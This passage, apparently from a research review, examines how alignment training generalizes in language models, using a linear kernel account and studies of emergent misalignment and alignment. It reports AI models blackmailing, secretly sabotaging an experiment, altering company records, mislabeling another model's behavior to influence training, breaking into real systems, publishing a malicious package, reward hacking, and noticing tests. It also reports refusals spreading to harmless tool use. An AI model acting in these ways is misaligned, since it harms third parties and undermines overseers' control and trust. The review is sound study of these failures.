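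Kutasov and colleagues also added tool definitions, which tell a model what tools it can call and how, to chat reinforcement-learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request. The requests were unchanged, and the tools were of no use for them. The model improved faster on the agent tests when its training included some of these tasks than when it trained on plain chat tasks alone.

An invented example shows how similarity would produce this. The first entry of an activation represents harmful content, and the second represents tool definitions. A harmful chat request is (1, 0). An agent scenario is (0.3, 1), because a few emails only imply the harm. With a linear head, the kernel between the two is 0.3. Adding unused tool definitions to the chat request makes it (1, 1) and raises the kernel to 1.3, so the same training step moves the agent's output more than four times as far.

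A harmless agent task, (0, 1), would also move by 1.0. Training on harmful requests with tools could therefore make agents refuse ordinary work, unless the training data also includes harmless tasks with tools. Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem when they added the refusal direction to activations. In Mistral and Llama, adding enough of it to stop nearly all unsafe calls also stopped 87% to 90% of tool calls on harmless requests.

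The experiment is a weaker test of similarity than it could have been. Kutasov and colleagues made the system prompts more varied and complex when they added the tools, so either change could have helped. They also call the improvement substantial in their introduction but small, though significant, in their results.

### Near-copies of the test and advice far from it

If similar prompts transfer best, the most effective training data should be scenarios almost identical to the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of these, each giving the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They also built a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

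| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, with the model's own good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI behaved well in every near-copy, yet the first set barely helped. To get the better answers, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt, then removed it before training. One such instruction asked the model to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. Both sets used the same kind of scenario, so prompt similarity can't explain why one worked so much better.

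The error term in the one-step formula might explain this. The model already behaved well in 78% of runs, so its own good answers would produce only small errors. Answers it wrote under a special instruction are less likely without that instruction, so they would produce larger errors. This fits another of their findings, that training was more effective when the prompt told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals and the answer was still a good one. Such a prompt makes the good answer less likely, which increases the error.

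The success of the advice data is harder to explain. In those conversations, the AI has no goal to protect and takes no action, yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. They also carried over better, and the model trained on them got the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behavior in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near-copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

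Similarity could still explain the carryover, because the kernel compares partial answers as well as prompts. Agents in these tests often write out their reasoning before they act, and when one considers whether to use someone's affair as leverage, its text may closely resemble the advice it was trained on. The content of the answers also mattered, which supports this explanation. Misbehavior was about 1% when Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to agree better with its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and 19% without this step.

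But nobody measured the gradients, and it is too easy to choose, after seeing the results, which part of a text had to be similar. Anyone who had compared only the prompts beforehand would have expected the near-copies to work better. The advice data isn't a unique case. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains outside the training domains.

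### Changing what the model falls back on

If a model falls back on its pretraining prior in unfamiliar situations, developers could try to improve that prior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI shapes the prior. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same general text but varied the added documents about AI. These documents, about 1% of the total, described AI systems behaving well or badly in difficult situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option over the aligned one when the prompt called it an AI assistant.

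| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Much of the benefit remained after fine-tuning. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. But these models were too small for agent work, and choosing between two described actions is much easier than noticing an ethical problem in the middle of a long task.

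Kutasov and colleagues tested agents. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably, none written specifically about blackmail. With a large enough training set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less encouraging results for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. Documents about good behavior helped on multiple-choice questions like those in the original study. But average results on the agent tests did not differ significantly between models trained on documents about good behavior, documents about bad behavior, or neither.

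One difference is that OpenAI gave its model no safety training afterwards. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents and safety training work much better together. They first trained models on documents explaining a specification for model behavior, including why fear of being replaced can distort a model's judgment. They then fine-tuned the models on single-turn chats that followed the specification. Misbehavior in the agent tests fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B, and neither stage alone lowered it nearly as much. However, the specification directly addressed self-preservation, which these tests measure.

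A smaller experiment suggests why the combination works. Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then trained both on the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy's documents said that these preferences reflect a belief in affordability, and after the cheese training its answers also favored cheaper art and transport. The second copy's documents said that the preferences reflect pro-American values, and its answers to political questions became more pro-American.

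The similarity account could explain this if the documents bring cheese and cheap transport closer together in the model's representations, so that later training on one affects the other. The relevant similarity would then be that of the model after training on the documents and just before fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues didn't measure. The need for later safety training can't fully explain OpenAI's result, because Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements when only generic chat training followed the documents.

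The effect of such documents can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. GLM-4.5-Air first read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the training examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew cut this to 13%.

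In chat, both versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally. A developer who asked them about their values could not have told that one of them had stopped acting on those values.

Rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated also carried over weakly. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of those examples, and the documents raised compliance with those two only from 19% to 53%. The task is small and artificial, and AI companies may have better methods, but developers face a similar problem with agents, which will always encounter situations that no example covered.

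### Failures found in summer 2026

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer misbehaved in the original tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. In another, a founder who is closing his company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in each kind of misbehavior.

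| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered but told the team | Altered company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

We can't use these numbers to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues developed each scenario by trying it on a few models until something went wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote, in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, that it might be in a test.

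The fraud results look like the failure to refuse that Gupta and colleagues measured. The sabotage is different because the agents acted out of an ethical concern. Claude Mythos Preview also acted out of an ethical concern in a test without tools, where it had to label whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused, for example, to help with mass surveillance. Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when the prompt said that a truthful label would train future models not to refuse, and 17% of the time when it said that the wrong label would do so. Ethical concerns like those taught in safety training may have carried over to these settings better than the habit of objecting openly.

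Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. In a simulated version of this exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

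Anthropic found no definite cause for these incidents but suspects that reward hacking, or learning to earn rewards by cheating on flawed training tasks, explains much of the difference between models in how often they try to break out of a test environment. A fallback on stories about AI therefore isn't the obvious explanation. In another simulation, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. Kutasov and colleagues considered this kind of bad generalization from other training less likely for Claude 4. Such generalization may matter more for newer models as developers expand reinforcement learning on agent tasks, and chat tests may not reveal it. Baines and colleagues cite a study of a reward-seeking Claude model that took destructive actions to earn rewards but looked the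 same as its ordinary counterpart in chat.

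## Does narrow good training spread as broadly as narrow bad training?

Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. If this spread doesn't depend on the training data being harmful, fine-tuning on a narrow set of good examples should improve behavior just as broadly, an effect called emergent alignment. Several teams reported such improvements in 2026. It is harder to say whether they match the harmful effect, because almost every experiment on harmful training starts from a model that already behaves well.

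### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a chat model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time, bad training raises the rate to 40%, and good training lowers it to 0%. The bad training changed the rate by 19 times as many percentage points. But the good training removed all the misalignment, while the bad training raised the rate by only 38 of a possible 98 points. Dividing each change by the largest change possible in that direction corrects for the low starting rate.

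The starting point also affects how much training changes the model, because in the one-step formula the effect on an unseen prompt is proportional to the output error on the training prompt. Suppose a score for good behavior runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.9. With a squared loss, a good example with a target of 1 has an error of −0.1, and a bad example with a target of 0 has an error of 0.9. If the learning rate and kernel are the same, the bad example changes the score on unseen prompts nine times as much as the good one. From a starting score of 0.5, the two changes would be equal and opposite. The linear account therefore predicts that bad training will change a well-behaved model more than good training will, even though it applies the same rule to both.

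A fair test would start both kinds of training from the same model, one whose behavior could get better or worse, and use the same number of examples for each. The examples should also be equally narrow, which is the hardest condition to meet. For example, honesty in medical conversations is a general virtue confined to one subject, so it is broader than insecure code, which is one specific fault.

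### Beneficial traits in a reinforcement-learning run

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model generate realistic conversations that call for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. The researchers replaced 5% of the ordinary training data in a reinforcement-learning run with these conversations. They also trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, using the same compute.

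The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

That training was broad. A second version used only health conversations for its 5%, which makes it closer to a mirror image of emergent misalignment. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points. The table gives four of the results outside health, scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The last column divides each gain by the largest gain possible.

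| Evaluation | Ordinary training | With health conversations | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 | 23% |
| Alignment questions | 94.0 | 98.3 | 72% |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 | 31% |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 | 17% |

The 3.7-point gain on general misalignment could be due to chance (p = 0.27), but the other three gains are statistically significant. The largest gain in points came on the coding tasks, where the comparison model had the most room to improve.

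The improvements depended more on the rewards than on the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original rewards. The prompts were the same, so prompt similarity alone can't explain the difference.

More frequent refusals explain part of the improvement. The model trained on all the domains refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on prompts that neither model refused, the model trained on all the domains still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations.

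It is less clear how narrow the health training was. A model rewarded for admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis is practicing something close to what a test of honest reasoning measures. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may share underlying behaviors with the training data, and they regard this as part of their hypothesis. Any such overlap makes the comparison with insecure code less direct, because those coding examples bear little resemblance to behaviors such as praising dictators.

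### Starting from a model that rarely refuses

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested good training on a model with much more room to improve. The model, a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful, initially gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. They then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. In the narrow versions, all the safety examples came from a single category, either harassment or illegal activity.

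A larger model produced the safety examples by criticizing and rewriting harmful replies according to one of four constitutions, or sets of principles. Three came from the ethical theories of consequentialism (which judges actions by their results), deontology (by duties) and virtue ethics (by good character). The fourth required the AI to be subordinate to humans.

The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers. The last two columns cover categories that Del Pinal and colleagues had screened out of the narrow training data. The starting model gave harmful answers to 97.6% of chemical and biological requests and 90.7% of misinformation requests.

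| Constitution | Trained on all categories | Trained on harassment | Trained on illegal activity | Chemical and biological, after harassment training | Misinformation, after illegal-activity training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 44.3% | 13.3% |
| Deontology | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Consequentialism | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% | 44.3% | 28.9% |

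Training on five hundred examples from one category removed most harmful answers in every case, including in the screened-out categories, but the effect spread unevenly. About a third or more of the chemical and biological answers were still harmful after harassment training, compared with 5% to 14% after illegal-activity training. Similarity could explain this, because asking where to buy drugs is more like asking how to rob a shop than like asking for an insult. But Del Pinal and colleagues didn't measure similarity, and they had screened the illegal-activity examples only for misinformation, so some may have involved chemicals.

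The order of the constitutions also changed. When the training covered all categories, virtue ethics was the safest, and consequentialism and deontology did not differ significantly. After harassment training, consequentialism was significantly safer than the others. On misinformation, the three ethical theories were about equal after broad training, but consequentialism did worse than the other two after illegal-activity training. A developer who picks a constitution by testing on the trained categories may therefore pick one that spreads less well to other categories. But each figure seems to come from a single training run, so another run might change the order.

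Every request in HarmBench is harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. But effects more specific than refusal also spread. The starting model agreed with duty-based ethics and with utilitarianism on a little over 60% of test statements each. After harassment training, the deontological model agreed with duty-based ethics on 96% and with utilitarianism on 35%, while the consequentialist model's figures were 32% and 84%. Each model's training answers gave reasons in the terms of its constitution, and the model then applied those reasons to questions unrelated to harassment.

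A much smaller experiment, done for a Harvard course on AI safety, fine-tuned an ordinary chat model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. GPT-4o had written the training data, about 6,000 answers to bioethics questions, by following four principles of medical ethics. On 50 questions about environmental policy, the model's alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, about a fifth of the possible gain. An earlier attempt with about 600 examples had failed. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and their coherence improved, so the small model may have learned to write more like GPT-4o without becoming more ethical.

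### How much data each direction takes

It takes little data to train a model to refuse or to stop refusing. Del Pinal and colleagues used 500 safety examples to train refusal, and in an influence-function study described earlier, 20 harmful examples were enough to remove most refusals.

Broader changes in behavior are less reliable. It took 6,000 examples of insecure code to misalign GPT-4o, and Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect from such code in only two of 12 open models. By contrast, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, shifted leading models toward narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism with as few as 36 items from personality questionnaires. Those items describe the intended personality fairly directly, whereas a security flaw is only indirect evidence of one. The amount of data needed may depend more on how plainly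 the examples reveal a trait than on whether the trait is good or bad.

Five percent of a long reinforcement-learning run can't be compared directly with any of these quantities, so we can't conclude from it whether good training needs more or less data than bad training.

### Undoing bad training

Good training can realign a misaligned model, but the evidence that recovery is unusually quick or lasting is weak. OpenAI researchers realigned a misaligned GPT-4o with fewer than 150 good examples. Rao and colleagues first saw even faster recovery in Qwen2.5 14B. As described earlier, most of that extra speed disappeared once they matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, though good training still realigned the model. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

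Recovery isn't always complete. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), the largest of three models, misaligned through trivia questions, had a harm score of 0.18 after realignment, near the original models' average of 0.07. The smallest model, misaligned through code, scored 0.21 before realignment and 0.23 after.

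A model that passes ordinary tests may have only partly recovered. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies: mixing good data into the bad, training on good data afterwards, and adding prompts that give the bad behavior an innocent explanation. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, said the treated models seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the original bad training. In one case, the training data were mostly normal recipes, but the seafood recipes contained something poisonous. The trained model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

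Under the linear account, good training can leave some misalignment behind. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for all chat prompts and the second is 1 only for prompts about code. Bad training teaches a linear head to give a coding prompt, (1, 1), a misalignment score of 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives each entry a weight of 0.5, so an ordinary question, (1, 0), scores 0.5. Good training on ordinary questions then lowers the first weight to 0 but doesn't change the second, so ordinary questions score 0 while the coding prompt still scores 0.5. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would conclude that the misalignment was gone.

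### Undoing good training

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good training protects a model from later bad training. They fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one with all the beneficial traits and one that had not yet had any of the reinforcement learning. The table shows how many points each lost.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait model |
|---|---|---|
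| HealthBench (medical answers) | 35 | 31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 30 | 21 |
| General misalignment | 36 | 8 |
| Alignment questions | 46 | 7 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | 27 | 16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but in the beneficial-trait model the damage spread much less to other subjects. The cause is uncertain. The two models differed by an entire reinforcement-learning run, 95% of which was ordinary training, and Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any long run of this kind might make existing good behavior harder to undo. In this test, they did not compare the beneficial-trait model with the model that had the same compute and only ordinary data.

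They did use that model to test resistance to harmful prompts. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered that model's average score on five health evaluations by 25 points, compared with 12 for the beneficial-trait model. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally. The beneficial-trait training therefore seems to have made the model harder to steer toward harm but not toward care, at least with prompts.

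A model's starting score can also distort the comparison. Training on bad medical advice lowered the earlier model's score on general misalignment by 36 points, while good health training gained only 3.7 points on the same measure. If the earlier model also started near 84, the bad training caused about 43% of the largest possible drop, and the good training achieved 23% of the largest possible gain. The ratio between the effects then falls from about ten to one to less than two to one. The two interventions also differed in method and quantity, so even the smaller gap may not mean much.

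Later training easily weakens the effects of other good training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that compassion instilled through midtraining declined when the model was later trained to be helpful. Reinforcement learning on 1,500 examples reduced compassion more than supervised fine-tuning on over three times as many. In some of the experiments on harmless data described earlier, training on 100 ordinary examples removed most of a model's refusals.

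### Tests in both directions

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct comparison of good and bad training in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). For each of the 12 combinations, they wrote 4,100 training prompts, each with one good and one bad answer. They misaligned chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters by training them on the bad answers from one combination, then trained those models on the good answers from the same or a different combination, using the same settings.

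In this experiment, good training spread more evenly than bad training because its effects depended much less on the task. Misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less well to other tasks. For example, a model that learned to tutor badly did so in every subject. Training on good answers from most combinations of subject and task reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, whichever task had caused them.

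The good and bad training used matching prompts and quantities but had different starting points. The bad training had to overcome everything the developers had done to make the model safe, while the good training only had to restore a model that had been safe one short fine-tune earlier.

Askin and colleagues found the same pattern when models learned from a teacher model's responses to harmless prompts. Misaligned teachers raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama 3.1 8B from 6.7% to between 58% and 72%, depending on the method, still below the teachers' 83%. Aligned teachers almost completely realigned misaligned students. Askin and colleagues suspect that the models' earlier safety training explains this difference. Filtering may also have contributed, because for two of the three methods they removed bad responses from the misaligned teachers' data but did not filter the aligned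 teachers' data.

One of their side experiments shows that a lopsided result can arise without any moral difference between the two behaviors. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which every question has two valid answers, and arbitrarily called one answer aligned and the other misaligned. Adding a direction to the aligned model's activations cut its "aligned" answers from 96% to 23%, while subtracting the same direction from the misaligned model raised its "aligned" answers only from 55% to 64%. Since the labels were arbitrary, the difference must have come from something like the order or amount of training.

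Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, also matched the starting points. They fine-tuned copies of the same model on equal numbers of documents that described AI users as either mostly helping others or mostly exploiting them. In one test, the model received $10 and chose how much to send to a stranger, who would get three times that amount and could return some of it. The original OLMo 3.1 32B sent $2.30 on average. The copy trained on documents about helpful users sent $3.40, and the copy trained on documents about exploitative users sent $1.10. The original amount could have risen or fallen further than it did in either case, and the two changes were almost the same size.

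Qwen3 32B's results were less clear-cut, since both the prosocial and antisocial copies sent more than the original. In a game about sharing a limited resource, one antisocial copy among four otherwise cooperative agents led all 15 groups to exhaust it. With one prosocial copy instead, 14 of 15 groups avoided exhausting the resource, but such groups were doing well anyway, so the copy had little to improve. The documents described users' behavior rather than the model's own, so this is an indirect test of emergent alignment.

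Evans told Qureshi that he would expect symmetry if researchers trained a misaligned model on a small, narrow set of very ethical behavior. Results from Del Pinal's and Askin's teams match his expectation so far. Nobody seems to have run the most controlled test, which would train one copy of a model with middling behavior on good answers and another on equally improbable bad answers to the same prompts, then compare how far the effects spread. Until someone does, there is no good evidence that bad training inherently spreads further. Well-behaved models do change more when trained on bad examples, but that would happen anyway because they have more room to get worse than to improve and start with higher error on bad examples.

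Evans's reservation is that developers need a very particular kind of alignment, whereas almost any kind of misalignment is bad. He mentions that Anthropic's constitution for Claude runs to about 100 pages. Developers also need alignment to be extremely reliable, because with a billion users, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behavior would affect a great many people. The best narrow training in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment cut the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 92% to just under 10%. That is impressive generalization from 500 examples, but the remaining rate is too high for any developer to release the model.

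## What follows for situations that training cannot include?

A developer who finds that a model's refusals fail in Hausa, or when the model has tools, can add examples of the problem to the training data. Nobody can do this for tasks that don't exist yet or that no one has thought of. Developers need a theory to judge how a model will behave on those tasks, and the linear account is a precise one.

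### The part that training cannot reach

In the linear account, the total change in the parameters, Δ, is a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients. A new situation x′ has a gradient g′, which splits into two parts:

g′ = s + r

The shared part, s, is the weighted sum of training gradients that comes closest to g′. The remainder, r, is perpendicular to every training gradient, so its inner product with Δ is zero:

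change in f(x′) = g′ · Δ = s · Δ

Only the shared part, s, transmits any change to the output on x′, however long training lasts. If s is 0.6 times one training gradient minus 0.2 times another, the output on x′ changes by 0.6 times the change on the first example minus 0.2 times the change on the second. *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* (2020) describes the kernel's solution as the smallest one that fits the training data. This also explains why training doesn't move along r, which would make the solution larger without improving the fit.

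Suppose a linear head computes a refusal score from three activation entries, which represent harmful content, chat format and tools. The model refuses when the score is positive. The pretrained weights are (0, 0, −1), so the model tends to comply when tools are involved. Training teaches it to score a harmful chat request, (1, 1, 0), as 1 and a harmless one, (0, 1, 0), as 0. The new situation is an agent task in which a few emails imply harm, (0.6, 0, 0.8).

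| Part of the new situation | Score before training | After chat training | After adding one harmful request with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the chat examples, (0.6, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Perpendicular to them, (0, 0, 0.8) | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Whole situation | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

After chat training, the model scores both chat requests perfectly but still carries out the agent task. More chat examples wouldn't help, because the third entry is zero in all of them. Training on a single harmful request with tools, (1, 0, 1), with a target of 1 is enough to correct the score.

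Real models have far more parameters than fine-tuning examples, so nearly every new prompt has some part perpendicular to the training examples. That part matters only where the pretrained model behaves badly. A large shared part doesn't guarantee safety either, because the model will help with a harmful task that mostly resembles harmless training examples with helpful answers.

Feature learning weakens the conclusion. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) shows that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In a real network, the gradient of the harmful chat request might drift from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0.5), and later training steps would then make the model more cautious with tools, or less cautious if the drift were to (1, 1, −0.5) instead. Kumar and colleagues also showed that full fine-tuning can change the output on an unfamiliar input without changing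 its features, because it changes the head applied to them. So the pretrained behavior may not survive in the new situation, but nothing ensures that a better one replaces it.

### The hopeful argument

Many researchers expect safety training to carry over to new situations because of what pretraining has already taught the model:

1. Pretraining gives a model broad concepts of honesty and harm that apply far beyond any safety dataset.
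2. Safety training attaches behavior, such as refusing, to those concepts.
3. A new harmful situation activates the concept of harm.
4. Therefore, the model will behave safely in the new situation too.

In terms of the split gradient, the argument is that the features relevant to safety lie in the shared part.

Beren Millidge defends the first premise in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Developers can often build a reward model, which scores answers during training, by adding a single linear layer to a language model. People often write about their values, so a model that learns to predict text also learns a great deal about those values. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, which takes much less skill than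 acting well under uncertainty.

The second premise is the weakest step. Millidge's evidence concerns a model's ability to judge, but chat models sometimes answer requests that their own activations represent as harmful. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, makes a similar objection in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). Soares writes that a capable AI will probably understand what people mean by "happiness", but that the hard part is getting it to pursue that concept. Millidge concedes part of this, acknowledging an incomplete understanding of how training instills values and warning that a model trained against a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

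Developers can try to shape how a rule generalizes by teaching the reasons for it. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed subrules. They trained models on documents about each specification and then on examples of following it. With only the rules, Qwen2.5 32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Subrules lowered this to 12% and explanations to 2%. The explanations evidently helped the model connect the rules to their purpose, though the tests covered only one family of agent scenarios.

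### The worried argument

The opposing argument accepts that the model has the right concepts but doubts that training selects them:

1. On every training example, several concepts call for the same answer.
2. Training corrects only the answers to those examples, so it can't settle which concept the model attaches to its behavior.
3. In some new situations, the concepts call for different answers.
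4. Therefore, the model may act on the wrong concept there, however well it did in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows that this can happen even when developers specify the task correctly. In the best-known example, an agent learns to play a video game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end. When researchers move the coin, the agent still runs to the right.

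The linear account supports the second premise. Suppose every good training answer is both honest and pleasing to the user, with activation (1, 1) and a target score of 1. Every gradient update is then a multiple of (1, 1), so training can't change the weights along (1, −1), the direction that distinguishes honesty from pleasing. Starting from zero, training gives each entry a weight of 0.5, so an honest but unwelcome answer, (1, 0), and a dishonest but pleasing one, (0, 1), both score 0.5.

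Pretraining can break the tie by making one feature stronger than the other. If the honesty feature is three times as strong, the training activation is (3, 1), and the same calculation gives the unwelcome truth a score of 0.9 and the flattering lie 0.1. If the pleasing feature is three times as strong, the scores are reversed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise concludes that the outcome depends mostly on the biases of the model and the training algorithm. In the cheese experiment described earlier, models trained on the same examples learned different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

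The linear account predicts a mixture in each case, because training gives some weight to every feature that the examples share. Soares distinguishes an AI that pursues a distorted version of the intended concept from one whose good behavior came from several drives that happened to balance during training. The predicted mixture is closer to the second kind.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares adds a reason to expect the problem to grow as models improve. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so capabilities tend to extend well beyond the training data. But a capable system could use those lessons to pursue almost any goal, and Soares sees no equally strong pressure toward the goals people want it to have. He compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception.

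*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) describes a mechanism for this difference. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When it uses that rule in engineering, its calculations fail, which gives it a reason to find the mistake. If the model has instead learned to want users to depend on it, nothing in the world contradicts that desire. The model may notice the desire, but its other values determine whether it wants to change it.

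This argument is weakest where it moves from "training leaves the choice open" to "the model will probably choose wrongly", because its premises show only that the model may choose wrongly. The evolution analogy doesn't justify the stronger claim, as Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, pointed out in a December 2025 talk. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to attach motives to, whereas a language model already has human-like concepts when safety training begins. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith adds that if today's fairly good behavior comes from a tangle of alien drives, such drives may continue to generalize about as well, but grants that they would make a model harder to predict.

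Worried researchers can answer that real training data often favors the wrong concept. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* points out that human raters sometimes prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, so a model that aims to please can score better than an honest one. The honesty feature then has to be strong enough to overcome this bias in the data. How often the data favors pleasing over honesty depends on the quality of the ratings, which developers can check.

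The larger claim about future capabilities is harder to test. Soares doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and admits that skeptics may therefore see little to change their minds until it is too late. This means current experiments can neither confirm nor refute much of the claim.

### Broadening the training data

*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes making safety training more varied in two ways. Developers would add new kinds of decision, such as whether to accept a clever argument that the model's real goal differs from its instructions. They would also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the length, wording and setting of each scenario. Robotics researchers did something similar to the second in 2016, when they trained a flying robot in simulation with randomly varied walls, lighting and furniture, which helped it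 fly in the real world.

The linear account shows why irrelevant variety could help. Suppose each training example is a harmful request in a different format, with an entry of 1 for harm and another entry of 1 for its own format. The target refusal score is always 1. After training on n formats, the smallest change in weights that fits them all gives harm a weight of:

n / (n + 1)

A harmful request in a format the model has never seen scores 0.5 after training on one format and 0.9 after training on nine, because a feature shared by all the examples can fit them with less total weight than a separate feature for each format.

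Varying the format can't separate two features that always occur together. If every harmful training request also uses alarming language, the weight on harm alone is n / (2n + 1), which never reaches 0.5. To raise the score of a calmly worded harmful request, developers need harmful examples without alarming language.

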